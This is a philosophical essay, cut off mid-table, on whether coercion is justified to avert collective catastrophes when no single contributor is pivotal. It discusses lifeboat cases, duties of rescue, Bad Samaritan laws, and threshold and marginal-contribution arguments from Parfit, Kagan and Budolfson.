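# Justifying coercion to prevent collective catastrophe when no single actor is necessary

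## The argument from rescue to coercion, and where it breaks

Governments tax, license, conscript and imprison people, mostly without asking each person's consent. One argument for this coercion appeals to what the coerced people themselves gain. Another appeals to what other people would suffer without it, and starts from small emergencies. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, and many people think that others may force her to if she refuses and nobody else can save the child. Perhaps, then, a government may make people do what prevents a flood, an epidemic or the collapse of public order. Christopher Wellman's *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law* defends the state itself in roughly this way.

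The step from the pond to the flood is harder than it looks, because one passer-by can save the child, while a levee takes hundreds of people and will usually hold whether or not any particular one of them helps dig. A resident who stays at home can accept that people ought to save lives when they can do so with little sacrifice, and even that force is sometimes permissible, and still ask why anyone needs to force her.

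### The argument in five steps

1. Some people face grave harm, and others can avert it at small cost to themselves.
2. Those who can avert grave harm to others at small cost to themselves have a duty to do so.
3. Others may enforce this duty when enforcement is necessary to avert the harm and proportionate to it.
4. Enforcement is necessary, because too few people will help without it.
5. Therefore others may coerce each person who refuses to help.

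Step 2 states the duty of easy rescue, which is limited by the burden or danger to the rescuer. Klosko (2003), in *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, illustrates this limit with two cases. A bystander must save a drowning child even if it ruins her expensive shoes, but ordinary morality does not require her to run into a burning building that may collapse at any moment, which would be heroic.

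Coercion, in step 5, means getting someone to act, or stopping them, by force or the threat of a penalty. In *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority*, Michael Huemer (2025) lists its ordinary forms as taking people's property, harming them physically, or threatening to do either. He presumes that coercion is wrong except in a narrow range of circumstances, such as self-defence. He imagines a lifeboat that is taking on water with too few people willing to bail, and he thinks a passenger with a gun may order the others to bail if nothing milder will work. Huemer is a libertarian who denies that any state has authority over anyone, so his example shows that someone can reject most of what governments do and still accept the argument on a small scale.

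Step 3 is a stronger claim than step 2, because not every duty is one that others may force a person to perform. A person who gives nothing to charity may act wrongly, yet few people think her neighbours may take her money. In *Social Samaritan Justice*, Laura Valentini distinguishes duties of justice from duties of beneficence. Duties of justice are enforceable, meaning that forcing someone to perform one does not wrong her. Forcing her to perform a duty of beneficence always wrongs her in at least one respect, although other considerations may outweigh that wrong. Whether easy rescue is a duty of justice or of beneficence is disputed, and the argument needs an answer.

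The conclusion concerns only what others may do to those who refuse. Legitimacy is the moral permission of a state or other body to coerce, which is separate from a duty to obey that body. An essay on the academic blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014) describes how either could exist without the other. On one imaginable theory, everyone must obey a central council that may never use force, while on another, a government may force its citizens to comply although none of them has any duty to obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes authority as justified coercion from authority as the capacity to impose duties on others. Usage varies, and Massimo Renzo (2011), in *State Legitimacy and Self-Defence*, counts a right to be obeyed as part of legitimacy. The narrower sense fits the argument better, since a passenger may have a duty to row without having any duty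 to do whatever the person with the gun tells her. Huemer emphasizes that the gun's owner may use it to make people bail, but has no right to decide what the others eat or to move money from one passenger to another, and that anyone else aboard could have used the gun for the same purpose.

Two conditions in step 3 limit the use of force. The necessity condition permits coercion only if less coercive means cannot avert the harm. If explaining how far away the land is would get everyone rowing, nobody may reach for the gun, and if a threat would be enough, nobody may use a club. The proportionality condition compares the harm coercion does with the harm it prevents. Breaking a man's arm to land an hour sooner would be disproportionate, but threatening him to save twenty lives would not. Coercion can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, a mild threat against someone whose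 help makes no difference may be proportionate to the lives at stake but still unnecessary.

### A lifeboat in three versions

Suppose twenty people are in a lifeboat, too far from land to swim. They will die when the food runs out unless enough of them row. Rowing is tiring but not dangerous, and all twenty are fit to do it. This case adapts one that Renzo devised to defend the state.

Rowing a boat to land is a better analogy for the problem than bailing it out. In *Natural Duties and Political Authority*, an essay for Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Renzo points out that people can bail by each grabbing a bucket, but to row they must agree on a direction, a technique and turns for rest. Rowing in this example also has a threshold, the number of contributions at which a collective harm occurs or is averted. If too few people row, the boat does not reach land in time, however hard they pull.

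| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowers needed (threshold) | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Passengers willing to row | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Passengers who refuse | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Rowers missing without coercion | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Whom the others must force | all 5 who refuse | some 3 of the 8 | nobody |

Some passengers may refuse to row because they are lazy, and others because they believe the current will carry the boat to shore. Renzo holds that even if only five wanted to row and fifteen refused, it could still be the five who have the right to use force.

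Whether the justification depends on what the passengers know is more contentious. Renzo holds that if the rowing turned out to be unnecessary, those who had forced others to row would have acted without justification, though an honest mistake might partly excuse them. Uwe Steinhoff, in *On Renzo’s Attempt to Ground State Legitimacy in a Right to Self-Defense*, objects to making justification depend on the facts alone. He imagines passengers who have no evidence that rowing will help but beat the others into rowing on a hunch that happens to be right. He thinks they commit assault. In the three versions here, the willing passengers know how many rowers the boat needs and who will not row, and they have already tried persuasion.

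### The gap

In version A the argument works, provided the duty is enforceable. Nobody can reach land unless all twenty row, including the five, so none of the five can propose a rescue that works without her rowing.

Even in this case, a person can be indispensable to the rescue without being pivotal. An act is pivotal if, given what everyone else does, it decides whether the threshold is reached. Suppose that one of the five refusers gives in while the other four hold out. The boat then has sixteen rowers and still needs twenty, so her rowing changes nothing. It would be pivotal only if the other four also rowed. A refuser who says that her effort would be wasted may therefore be right, as long as the others make the same excuse and are allowed to keep refusing.

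Version B breaks the argument. Step 4 is true in this version, because without coercion the boat has only twelve rowers and everyone dies. But the willing passengers need just three more rowers, and they can choose them from the eight who refuse in 56 ways. Mara, one of the eight, is in 21 of those groups. Any of the other 35 would bring everyone ashore, including Mara, without her rowing. So the others don't have to force Mara, and the same is true of each of the other seven. Yet if the willing passengers excuse all eight for this reason, the boat never reaches land.

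The argument fails at the move from step 4 to step 5. The rescue requires the willing passengers to force some of those who refuse, but it does not follow that there is any particular person they must force. The two claims are equivalent when there is only one rescuer, which is why the argument looks sound in the pond case. When there are many contributors, the group may need to coerce some of its members even though no particular member has to be coerced.

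Two bystanders are enough to produce this result. If a second capable bystander stands beside the pond, equally unwilling, the child needs only one of them. Valentini runs into the same difficulty when she asks who has a right to help from whom. If a person in danger has an enforceable right only against someone uniquely placed to save her, she loses that right as soon as another able bystander arrives. Valentini's example is Glenda Moore, who lost hold of her two small sons in the flood on Staten Island during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and knocked on several doors for help. Nobody came out, and both boys died. Any one household could have taken her in and called the emergency services, so each could have said that another might do it. It is hard to believe that refusing her was more acceptable because other households could have helped.

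The necessity condition, as usually stated, does not settle version B. It compares means by how coercive they are, and forcing Mara and two others is no more coercive than forcing some other three. If the condition limits the total amount of force, it allows forcing any group of three, but if it protects each person individually, it seems to rule out forcing any of the eight, because the boat could be saved without forcing that particular person.

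Version C is worse for the argument because step 4 is false. Fifteen people are willing, fifteen are enough, and the boat arrives safely without threats, so the rowers' lives do not depend on forcing the five who sit idle. Their natural complaint against the five is free riding, which means enjoying a benefit or an exemption that exists only because others carry the burden. In version A nobody can free ride, since the boat is lost if even one person doesn't row. In version C five people do, and each of the fifteen becomes pivotal, because if one of them stops, the threshold is missed. Renzo asks whether the rowers may force passengers whose help they do not need, and finds it not obvious that the rowers should do all the work, but does not settle the question.

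Step 2 has a related difficulty. No passenger in any version can move the boat alone, so the duty to save everyone is first a collective duty, which only the group can perform. The five steps again leave out how much of that duty falls on Mara when the group can fulfill it without her.

Most large perils resemble versions B and C more than version A. Tax systems survive some evasion, and vaccination can stop an outbreak with some people unvaccinated. In his defence of the state, Renzo concedes that if a state could perform its vital functions while leaving a certain number of people outside its authority, it would have no right to subject those whose subjection was unnecessary. He doubts that states can exempt many people and still perform those functions, but he does not try to explain the concession away.

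### Failing to help and helping to cause

So far, the danger comes from the distance and the shortage of food. Nobody aboard created it, though the idle passengers are failing to help avert the harm. The case changes if each of the twenty has brought a heavy trunk aboard and the boat will sink if it carries more than fifteen. A passenger who refuses to give up her trunk then helps cause the danger. A factory that discharges waste into a river is like this passenger, while a neighbour who refuses to join the clean-up is like the passengers who won't row.

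The difference matters to enforcement because nearly everyone accepts that others may stop a person from harming them, but some libertarians, as Renzo notes, deny that there is any duty to help strangers, or at least that others may enforce one. Renzo also distinguishes force against the source of a threat from force against a bystander, as when someone breaks into a stranger's cottage to avoid freezing to death. In his own boat case, the refusers are a threat because their weight adds to the danger, a detail that the three versions above leave out. Steinhoff replies that refusing to submit to a state's authority is not a threat.

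Changing the example from oars to trunks does not by itself close the gap in the argument. If there are twenty trunks aboard and five must go over the side, any five will do. The owner of any one trunk can therefore say that the boat would be just as safe if five other owners gave up theirs.

Some defenders of coercion reply that a single contribution may matter after all, by a small amount or with some probability. Others argue that the rule, or the whole set of coercive acts, has to be necessary, but forcing each person does not. A third reply is that each passenger owes a fair share of the rowing, whether or not her rowing is needed to reach safety. Finally, when people help to cause a harm together, taking part may be wrong, and coercion to prevent it may be justified, even if the harm would happen anyway.

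## When a duty to rescue may be enforced

Unlike the lifeboat case, the pond case has only one rescuer, so there is no question of who must help. It is therefore easier to see what makes a duty to help enforceable and how much others may force her to give up.

### How much a rescue may cost

Philosophers usually define the duty of easy rescue as a duty to help only when the sacrifice is minimal. In *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, Rulli and Millum (2014) doubt that "minimal" is the right limit. Suppose a child is caught on a railway line and a man can save her by pushing his expensive sports car in front of the train. Many people think he must, although losing the car is a large sacrifice. Psychiatrists also have a duty to warn anyone a dangerous patient threatens, even though an American doctor who breaks a patient's confidence may risk civil or criminal liability.

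The sports car seems a reasonable sacrifice because a child's life is worth so much more. Giubilini and Savulescu (2019), in *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics*, call this a comparative limit. It rises with the harm at stake, as in Peter Singer's principle that we ought to prevent bad things whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. An absolute limit stays fixed, however much good a larger sacrifice would do. Hardly anyone thinks a healthy person must die so that surgeons can use her organs to save five patients. Giubilini and Savulescu adopt the absolute limit because it is less controversial.

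Let *c* be the loss to the rescuer and *h* the harm she can prevent. Under an absolute limit, she must help if *c* is at most some fixed amount *k*; under a comparative limit, she must help if *c* is at most *rh*, where *r* is a fraction below one. Both rules can require a passer-by to ruin her shoes to save a child drowning in a pond, but only the comparative limit rises with *h*. Even if *r* is only one thousandth, the comparative rule obliges a person to give up her life to prevent a million deaths. Someone who argues from the pond to a great catastrophe can therefore justify very large demands by choosing a comparative limit. But the general agreement about the pond lends those demands little support, because it concerns an easy rescue.

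### Why others may use force

Even if a person ought to perform an easy rescue, others might not be permitted to force her to. The political theorist David Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, argues that a person in danger has a right to be saved, so others may enforce the duty. He imagines a strong swimmer sitting on a beach, watching a bather struggle. On his view, a bystander who cannot swim may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea unless he goes in.

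The bather's danger does not explain why the duty to help falls on this swimmer in particular. Millions of people elsewhere could also save a life with little sacrifice, and nobody threatens their property to make them do so. In a 1970 House of Lords case, Lord Reid rejected the idea that "mere accidental propinquity" could create a legal duty, though he allowed that it might create a moral one.

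Miller agrees that distance has no moral importance in itself, so he looks at what usually comes with being close. Normally only someone nearby knows of the danger and can act in time, so the victim depends on that one person. The two also meet face to face, and he thinks it would be appalling to look at someone in desperate need and walk away. Finally, he suggests that people claim control over the space around their bodies and should accept some responsibility for what happens to others inside it.

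All of these have exceptions. A drone operator might be the only person able to save someone far away, an unconscious victim does not meet the rescuer, and a bather a hundred yards out is well beyond anyone's personal space. Miller answers the last objection by arguing that a woman may demand that a stalker leave the whole area in which she can see him, so the space a person can make claims about sometimes extends further. The comparison is strained, because stalking is objectionable at any distance and the woman's claim against the stalker does not make her responsible for everyone else in the street. The victim's dependence on one rescuer is a better explanation, but it covers only single rescuers, so Miller needs a separate account of groups.

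Valentini doubts that even unique dependence creates a right. In her example, Tom and Greg set out on the same excursion abroad. Tom hires a local guide, Jack, and Greg goes alone. Both are injured, and Jack can easily help both and should. Tom can demand help under his contract, but Valentini finds no basis for Greg to demand it. Rights against a particular person usually come from a relationship with that person, such as a contract, a family or shared citizenship.

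Valentini bases her own account on citizenship. People who live under the same laws constantly limit one another's freedom, and laws that left some of them helpless when others could easily assist would be unjust. The state therefore owes its citizens help. Its emergency services cannot be everywhere, so a citizen who is nearby must sometimes act for the state, much as a professor pays for a visiting speaker's dinner and claims the money back from the university. Valentini suggests a tax deduction for rescuers, so that nobody does more than others merely because she was nearby.

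On this account, people who recklessly brought their trouble on themselves have no right to be rescued, and neither do foreigners from a country that is entirely independent of the rescuer's own. Miller objects to tying rescue to citizenship. He thinks a traveller has as strong a duty to save a stranger abroad as at home, and must run the same risks to do it. Valentini can reply that few countries today are independent in the relevant sense, and that even when the foreigner has no right to be rescued, a duty of beneficence still forbids leaving them to drown. Others may enforce that duty in an emergency as the lesser evil, though the rescuer can then claim compensation.

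Miller and Valentini would both permit threatening the swimmer to make him save the bather, but they disagree about whether he has a legitimate complaint afterwards. Miller thinks he has none, while Valentini thinks he has one if the bather swam out recklessly or came from a country unconnected to his own. Miller's verdict on the foreign bather is easier to accept, because her nationality seems to have no bearing on whether the swimmer forced to save her has been wronged.

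Neither account is much help in justifying a whole state by appeal to the duty to rescue. Miller concludes that the duty is stringent but narrow, and that philosophers cannot simply extend it to global poverty or refugees. Valentini's version is broader, and she uses it to defend the $51 billion that the US Congress voted for the victims of Hurricane Sandy. But her version presupposes a state with duties to its citizens, so it can help settle what an existing state may make people do, but not why there may be a state at all.

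### The case against enforcement

A libertarian can agree that the idle swimmer behaves abominably, but she denies that the bather's need gives anyone a claim to the swimmer's body or time. On her view, people owe each other non-interference, and they acquire enforceable duties to help only by doing something, such as signing a contract or taking a job. A lifeguard who lets someone drown has broken an agreement to help, whereas the swimmer never made one. Most people accept that others may not use force to prevent some wrongs, such as voting for an unjust party, and the libertarian thinks refusing to rescue someone is also a wrong of this kind.

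In *The Legitimacy and Limits of Punishing “Bad Samaritans”*, Luke William Hunt (2021) summarizes the philosopher Eric Mack's objection to the claim that the swimmer helps to cause the death. If failing to prevent an event counts as causing it, there seems to be no principled way to say whose failures count. The swimmer did not save the bather, but neither did anyone who could have gone to the beach that day but stayed at home.

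Another objection is that enforcement favours some people's values over others'. Valentini develops it from the work of H. M. Malm. Mary and John each pass an old lady who seems to be hurt. If they stopped to help, Mary would miss her shift at an animal sanctuary and John would miss church. If the law excuses only one of them, it ranks religion above environmentalism or the reverse. Valentini replies that any law with content burdens somebody's convictions, and that even the prohibition of murder burdens an extremist who would kill to protect the environment. Her reply shows that the state cannot avoid taking some view of what matters in life, but not how much weight the law should give to a missed church service. Giubilini and Savulescu would judge sacrifices by a standard that most people could reasonably accept, and let those with deep objections opt out through a burdensome procedure,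 as long as the exemptions did not endanger the public good.

Miller tries to reassure libertarians that the duty takes away very little freedom. Few people ever encounter someone who needs rescuing, and anyone might need rescuing themselves. He admits that this will not satisfy strict libertarians, because the size of the burden is not their main concern. They hold that another person's need can affect what someone ought to do with her possessions and time, but cannot make them any less hers.

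This position is consistent, and no example will refute it. But it becomes uncomfortable when the bather will drown unless someone threatens to damage a camera. A libertarian may accept that death, or she may say, as Huemer does about his lifeboat, that an emergency can justify force. In that case, her view differs from Valentini's account of the lesser evil mainly in how often the justification applies and what the coerced person can claim afterwards.

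### Laws that punish failure to rescue

In July 2017, five teenage boys in Florida watched a man named Jamel Dunn drown in a pond. They filmed him for two minutes while he screamed for help. They laughed at him and called nobody. Hunt reports that the boys were not charged with failing to help, because Florida had no law requiring anyone to give help or send for it.

A Bad Samaritan law, which would have applied to them, makes it a crime not to help someone in an emergency when helping would be easy. (Good Samaritan laws protect people who give reasonable help from being sued or prosecuted over it.) Hunt counts only a handful of American states with Bad Samaritan laws, though many states require people to report certain crimes, in some cases only violent crimes against children. According to Valentini, a number of countries in continental Europe and Latin America also punish failure to rescue.

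After Hurricane Sandy, a commentator in the *New York Times* proposed a statute of this kind, which Hunt reproduces. It would apply to anyone who knows that another person is in imminent danger or has suffered serious physical harm, and who fails to give reasonable assistance. The maximum penalty would be a $5,000 fine and three months in prison. The statute would not require heroism. At the Florida pond, a phone call to emergency services would presumably have been enough. Courts would have to decide what assistance was reasonable, but as Valentini points out, they already make similar judgements about self-defence.

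### Making someone help, taking her property, and punishing her

Miller thinks others may enforce the duty of rescue, but he does not take a position on whether the law should punish people who neglect it. He can leave that question open because punishment needs a different justification from enforcement. Threatening the swimmer may save the bather, and the necessity condition permits the threat if nothing milder would work. A fine the following month cannot save her, so anyone defending it has to argue that the swimmer deserves it or that it will make future bystanders more willing to help. Somebody must also have the standing to try him.

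Enforcing a duty to rescue can look much like punishing someone for breaching it. If the swimmer ignores the threat to the camera, Miller would let the other person unscrew the lens and throw it into the water to prove that the threat was serious. This is still an attempt to save the bather. Once she has drowned, throwing in the rest of the camera would be private punishment. In a legal system, enforcement and punishment depend on each other, since few people would take a statutory penalty seriously if courts never imposed it.

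Suppose there is no swimmer on the beach, only a rowing boat whose owner has gone home. A rescuer may take the boat. The owner has not refused to help and does not know that anyone is in danger, so the permission cannot depend on his neglecting a duty. The bather's need temporarily outweighs the owner's right to decide who uses his boat. The owner has done nothing to be punished for, and he can expect to get the boat back and plausibly to be paid for any damage.

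States draft people, take money from them, and fine or imprison those who resist. A justification for one of these acts does not automatically cover the others. This matters for Wellman's argument because his main example involves taking property.

### From a borrowed car to the state

As a child, Wellman was baffled by a bumper sticker that equated taxation with slavery. He later found the comparison surprisingly hard to dismiss, because both the slave owner and the state take what a person earns without her consent. Citizens' gains from having a state do not justify this. A rugged individualist might prefer the risks of living without one. Even if everyone gained, that would not make consent unnecessary, just as an investment company may not seize a person's savings because it would manage them well.

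Wellman therefore appeals to what *other people* would suffer without a state. In an example that Klosko summarizes, Beth has a heart attack while walking with Alice. She will die unless Alice gets her to a hospital at once, and Carolyn's unlocked car is nearby. Wellman thinks Alice may take the car, which she later returns with an apology. Carolyn has not consented and gains nothing, but in his view Beth's danger outweighs Carolyn's usual right to her car. He thinks a state may coerce its citizens for the same reason.

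Wellman's defence of the state makes three claims:

1. States provide vitally important benefits.
2. Nobody could secure these benefits without states.
3. States can provide them without imposing unreasonable costs on the people they coerce.

The car case has the same three parts. A life is at stake, no ambulance is standing by, and Carolyn loses the use of her car only for a while. To support the first two claims, Wellman imagines life without a state. Even well-meaning people would quarrel about property, since it is clear enough that someone who catches a fish in the sea owns it, but much less clear who owns what in a modern economy. Dishonest people would steal with less fear of punishment, and others would spend their time guarding things instead of making them. Victims would have to punish offenders themselves. They would sometimes punish the wrong person or punish too harshly, and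 even when they did neither, the offender's friends might think they had and take revenge.

This is a good case for having some system of law, but it does not yet show that the state must coerce every resident. To show that, Wellman adds the premise that governments could not function effectively without coercing virtually everyone in their territory. The lifeboat problem then returns, because "virtually everyone" allows a few exceptions and a resident may ask why she could not be one of them.

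Wellman's second example, also in Klosko's summary, resembles a state more closely than the car case does because it involves coordination. A group of people need a bus to escape from danger, and Alice, Beth and Carolyn each own part of one. Wellman holds that a mechanic may take the parts and assemble the bus, and that the state may force the three women to hand them over. But if the bus cannot run without all three parts, each woman is in the same position as the refusers in version A of the lifeboat, where the group needed everybody. A country with millions of taxpayers is more like a bus with thousands of spare parts, because it can function without any one taxpayer. To explain why citizens also have a duty to obey, Wellman appeals to fairness as well, treating obedience as each person's share of the rescue.

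In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Wellman's essays raises a different worry. Wellman gives individuals "dominion" over their own affairs, and the reviewer finds it unclear how this fits with giving other people positive rights to their help. If Carolyn's dominion is strong enough to keep out the investment company, why does it yield to Beth? Wellman's answer, as Klosko reports it, is that the danger to others creates moral reasons that outweigh the presumption in favour of a person's control of her own affairs. But then whether Carolyn's dominion should yield depends heavily on how much she loses.

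### Whether a state costs too much

Carolyn loses very little. Klosko thinks the example would be far less clear if Alice never returned the car, and he notes that a single bus part is presumably useless to its owner. States demand more, since they collect heavy taxes and in wartime may order citizens to fight and possibly die. Klosko argues that a duty that lapses when its burden becomes unreasonable cannot support such demands, and therefore cannot support some of the central functions of a state.

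Wellman answers in a footnote that the costs of citizenship are often substantial, but the benefits are much greater, so the net costs do not look unreasonable. The woman who gives up her bus part, for example, also gets a seat on the bus. Klosko objects that Wellman is now counting benefits to the coerced person herself. Elsewhere Wellman rejects theories based on fairness as paternalistic because they impose burdens on people in return for benefits that the state thinks they need.

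Wellman has a partial defence. The passage that Klosko quotes against him rules out justifying coercion by "merely citing" its benefits to the coerced person. Wellman could say that the danger to others justifies the coercion, and that her own benefits only reduce the burden on her. Giubilini and Savulescu reason this way about compulsory vaccination. In their view, the protection a vaccinated person receives lowers her net burden and strengthens the case for compulsion, but could not justify compulsion by itself.

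The distinction is sound, but someone still has to put a value on the benefits. Suppose a resident pays 30 in taxes for protection that the state values at 100 and she values at 5. She gains 70 by the state's valuation and loses 25 by her own. The rugged individualist is in her position, and if the state may use its own figure, the paternalism that Wellman wanted to avoid returns. Subtracting benefits from burdens helps even less in the case of a conscript who dies in his first week at the front.

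Rulli and Millum point out that the burden of rescue can also be reduced by spreading it. Taxpayers together pay for a fire department, and firefighters receive compensation for the danger they face. A similar scheme could compensate the man on the railway line for his sports car. A rescue that would ruin one person financially may cost each of a million people almost nothing. This weakens Klosko's objection about money, though the same taxpayers pay for many rescues and the total can still be heavy. It does not answer his point about war, because the risk of death falls on particular soldiers. Klosko would keep the samaritan principle as a supplement to theories based on returning benefits received. Those theories cannot explain why anyone should pay to support people who give nothing in return, but a duty of rescue might.

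### Paying for what exceeds easy rescue

Giubilini and Savulescu hold that, other things being equal, public policies should force people to do only what they would have a moral duty to do anyway. They distinguish how demanding a requirement is from how coercive it is. A heavy fine for refusing a fluoride pill is very coercive, although taking the pill demands almost nothing. They argue that the more a policy demands, the weaker the case for coercion. If a state must sometimes demand more than an easy rescue, it may at least owe people something in return.

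They apply this to three public health measures. Vaccination is a small burden for most people and benefits them too, so the state may punish refusal and owes no compensation. Going without antibiotics for a painful but mild infection, in order to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, is probably too great a burden to be a duty, so the state should offer incentives instead. Some patients will decline, which is acceptable as long as they are few. The incentive must not be so small that it exploits poor people who feel unable to refuse it.

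Quarantine is the hardest of the three, because it is very demanding and the state cannot let people opt out when one infected person at liberty may infect many others. Here Giubilini and Savulescu would allow coercion with compensation. The compensation should grow with *L* − *M*, where *L* is the burden the law imposes and *M* is the burden a person would have a duty to bear anyway. Someone exposed to a dangerous disease already has a duty to avoid unnecessary physical contact, but confinement, lost income and the risk of catching the disease from others in quarantine go beyond that duty. The state should first make the confinement as bearable as it can by providing food, clean water, sanitation and a way to talk to family. It should then compensate for the remaining burden with money or another benefit, such as priority in future medical treatment.

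Giubilini and Savulescu think compensation is due because too much was demanded of the person. Valentini instead thinks it is due when others have violated a person's rights by forcing her to be beneficent, which could happen even if helping was only a small burden.

Their proposal gives Wellman a better answer to Klosko than the footnote does. If Alice wrecks the car, somebody should buy Carolyn a new one, and if a state needs more from a citizen than easy rescue allows, it should compensate the citizen for the excess. But the money comes from other taxpayers, and there is also a limit to what they can be required to pay. Money also cannot compensate a conscript who is killed. Nor does compensation explain why the state may demand more than easy rescue allows. For quarantine, the explanation is that an infected person is a danger to others, which is a stronger ground for force than her failure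 to help them.

Vaccination looks like the most secure of the three cases because the burden on each person is so small. But Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that one more vaccinated person often makes no significant difference to herd immunity, which exists when enough people are immune that even the unprotected are unlikely to catch the disease. They therefore base the duty to get vaccinated partly on fairness, and stretch the term "easy rescue" to cover it. The passer-by at the pond had a simpler reason to act, since the child would die without her help.

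## What one contribution changes

In version B of the lifeboat, where the boat is three rowers short, Mara can truthfully say that her rowing would change nothing as long as the other seven refusers keep refusing. People make the same excuse about voting, pollution and overfishing, and it is often a bad one. Whether it is a good excuse depends on how people's acts combine. Mara may be what philosophers call a marginal contributor, one of many people whose own act or omission makes little or no difference to whether the harm occurs, but she has to show that she is one.

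Contributions combine in four common ways. Some harms add up, as when each car on a crowded road delays all the others a little. Others occur only past a threshold, as when the fish in a lake recover from moderate fishing but die out once the catch passes a certain size. Sometimes any one actor can cause the whole harm. For example, a single laboratory that lets a virus escape may start an epidemic, however careful the others are. Sometimes another actor steps in when one withdraws, as when a rival dealer sells the weapons that the first refused to sell.

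### Harms that add up

Suppose that a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. Together they lose more than half an hour, while the driver may save only ten minutes. Derek Parfit (1984) observes in *Reasons and Persons* that most people would think a two-second delay too trivial to matter morally, but if all commuters ignore delays of that size, they all sit in traffic every day.

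One way to correct for this is to imagine the same total harm falling on one person, an idea from Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In Glover's story, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. They begin to have moral doubts, so on the next raid each bandit takes one baked bean from each of a hundred bowls. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anybody's meal, but the villagers go just as hungry. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) calls such cases Glover Pairs and argues that the two acts in each pair are morally equivalent.

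Parfit compares two cases, each with a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In the first, which he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to one victim. The victim cannot perceive the effect of any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. In the second, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer exactly as before, though no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. It is hard to believe that this change makes the torturers innocent.

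Parfit offers two explanations of why the torturers still act wrongly. The first is that each torturer adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, and so inflicts as much pain in total as he did in the Bad Old Days. This requires that pain can get worse without the victim being able to notice, which Parfit believes but many people deny. The second is that each torturer belongs to a group that together causes great suffering, even if his own act hurts nobody.

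To separate the two explanations, Parfit imagines a day when only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as five hundred turns of the switch would produce, and he presses his button once. If that is wrong, it cannot be because of what a group does. Parfit was inclined to think it was wrong, but in 1984 he still preferred the explanation that appeals to the group, because fewer people would dispute it. By 1988 he had changed his mind, and asked why it should matter to the victims, or to anyone, whether it was lightning or other torturers that had already half-primed the machines.

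Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects imperceptible pain but still thinks that each torturer may make a difference. He imagines someone asking a victim "are you in pain?" after each of a thousand switches is flipped. If no switch changed how the victim felt, he would still say "no" after the thousandth. Since he is in agony by then, at least one switch must have made a difference that he could feel. That difference may be very slight, perhaps that he reports mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. On Kagan's view, a pain that seems to grow imperceptibly has small thresholds in it, and anyone who flips a switch risks crossing one.

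Julia Nefsky objected in a 2011 reply to Kagan that some of these cases have no thresholds. "Pain", like "heap", may have no exact boundary, so there may be no fact about which switch first made the victim worse off. Kagan can answer that he means a change in what the victim feels, not the point at which the word "pain" starts to apply. But feelings themselves may not always have exact boundaries. The dispute matters little for traffic or overfishing, because lost minutes and lost fish can be counted whether or not anybody notices them.

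### The chance of tipping a threshold

When a harm has a threshold, most contributions do nothing and a few do a great deal. A person who doesn't know which kind hers will be has to consider the probability that it will matter. Suppose Mara thinks each of the other seven refusers has a 50% chance of giving in and rowing. Her rowing is pivotal if exactly two of them do. That happens in 21 of the 128 equally likely combinations, so her chance of being pivotal is about 16%. With twenty lives at stake, her rowing saves about 3.3 lives in expectation (20 × 21/128).

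Kagan uses this reasoning to defend consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. His main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken. Suppose a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. A customer then has about a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more birds, so the expected effect of her purchase is one more chicken. If the crates hold 100, her chance falls to about 1 in 100 but the order rises to 100 birds, so the expected effect is the same.

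Kagan points out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on how many people buy a chicken that day, not on who is the twenty-fifth. If exactly 25 people buy one, all 25 are pivotal, because the butcher would not have placed the order had any one of them stayed away. If 67 people buy one, nobody is pivotal, because the butcher would also have ordered two crates after 66 sales. The customer usually has no idea what the total will be. Kagan's general formula uses *n* for the number of people who act, *B* for the total harm and *g* for the total benefit, both written as positive amounts. The expected net effect of one act is *g/n* − *B/n*, which is negative whenever the harm exceeds the benefit.

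Kagan admits one exception. If a customer knew for certain that 66 other people would buy chickens that day, and that the butcher ordered in crates of 25, she would know that her purchase changed nothing. A consequentialist could then object only to the influence she might have on other people's habits. Kagan thinks such knowledge is rare.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), Mark Budolfson argues that people often know enough to get much closer to this exception than Kagan allows. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the following month only if he sold more than 18,000. For a purchase to add one shirt in expectation, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being sale number 18,001. Given Richard's sales records, the chance is far lower.

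Budolfson argues that meat production has similar buffers. Shops throw away some meat or sell it for dog food, and ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, so the effect of a single purchase is absorbed before it reaches the farm. He also gives the example of electricity, where one household that turns off its lights changes the load on a large grid by too little for the power companies to measure. Budolfson objects to assuming a 1/*n* chance of reaching the threshold in these cases, not to the claim that a threshold exists.

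The size of the disagreement is easier to see with larger stakes. Suppose that a catastrophe will kill a million people if too many of 1,001 actors defect, meaning that they fail to take some precaution. Consider one of them, and suppose that each of the other 1,000 defects independently with probability one half. If exactly 500 other defectors would make her pivotal, the probability that she is pivotal is

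C(1000, 500) / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.025,

where C(1000, 500) is the number of ways of choosing 500 people from 1,000. Her defection therefore causes about 25,000 deaths in expectation. This is far more than an equal share of the harm, which for 501 defectors would be about 2,000 deaths each. But if it takes exactly 600 others to make her pivotal, the probability falls to about 5 in 100 billion, and the expected number of deaths to about 0.00005.

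These figures assume that the probability of defection is known to be exactly one half. The table shows how her chance of being pivotal and the expected deaths change when that probability is less certain.

| What she knows about each other actor's probability of defecting | Pivotal if exactly 500 others defect | Pivotal if exactly 600 others defect |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 50% | 2.5% (25,000 deaths) | 5 in 100 billion (0.00005 deaths) |
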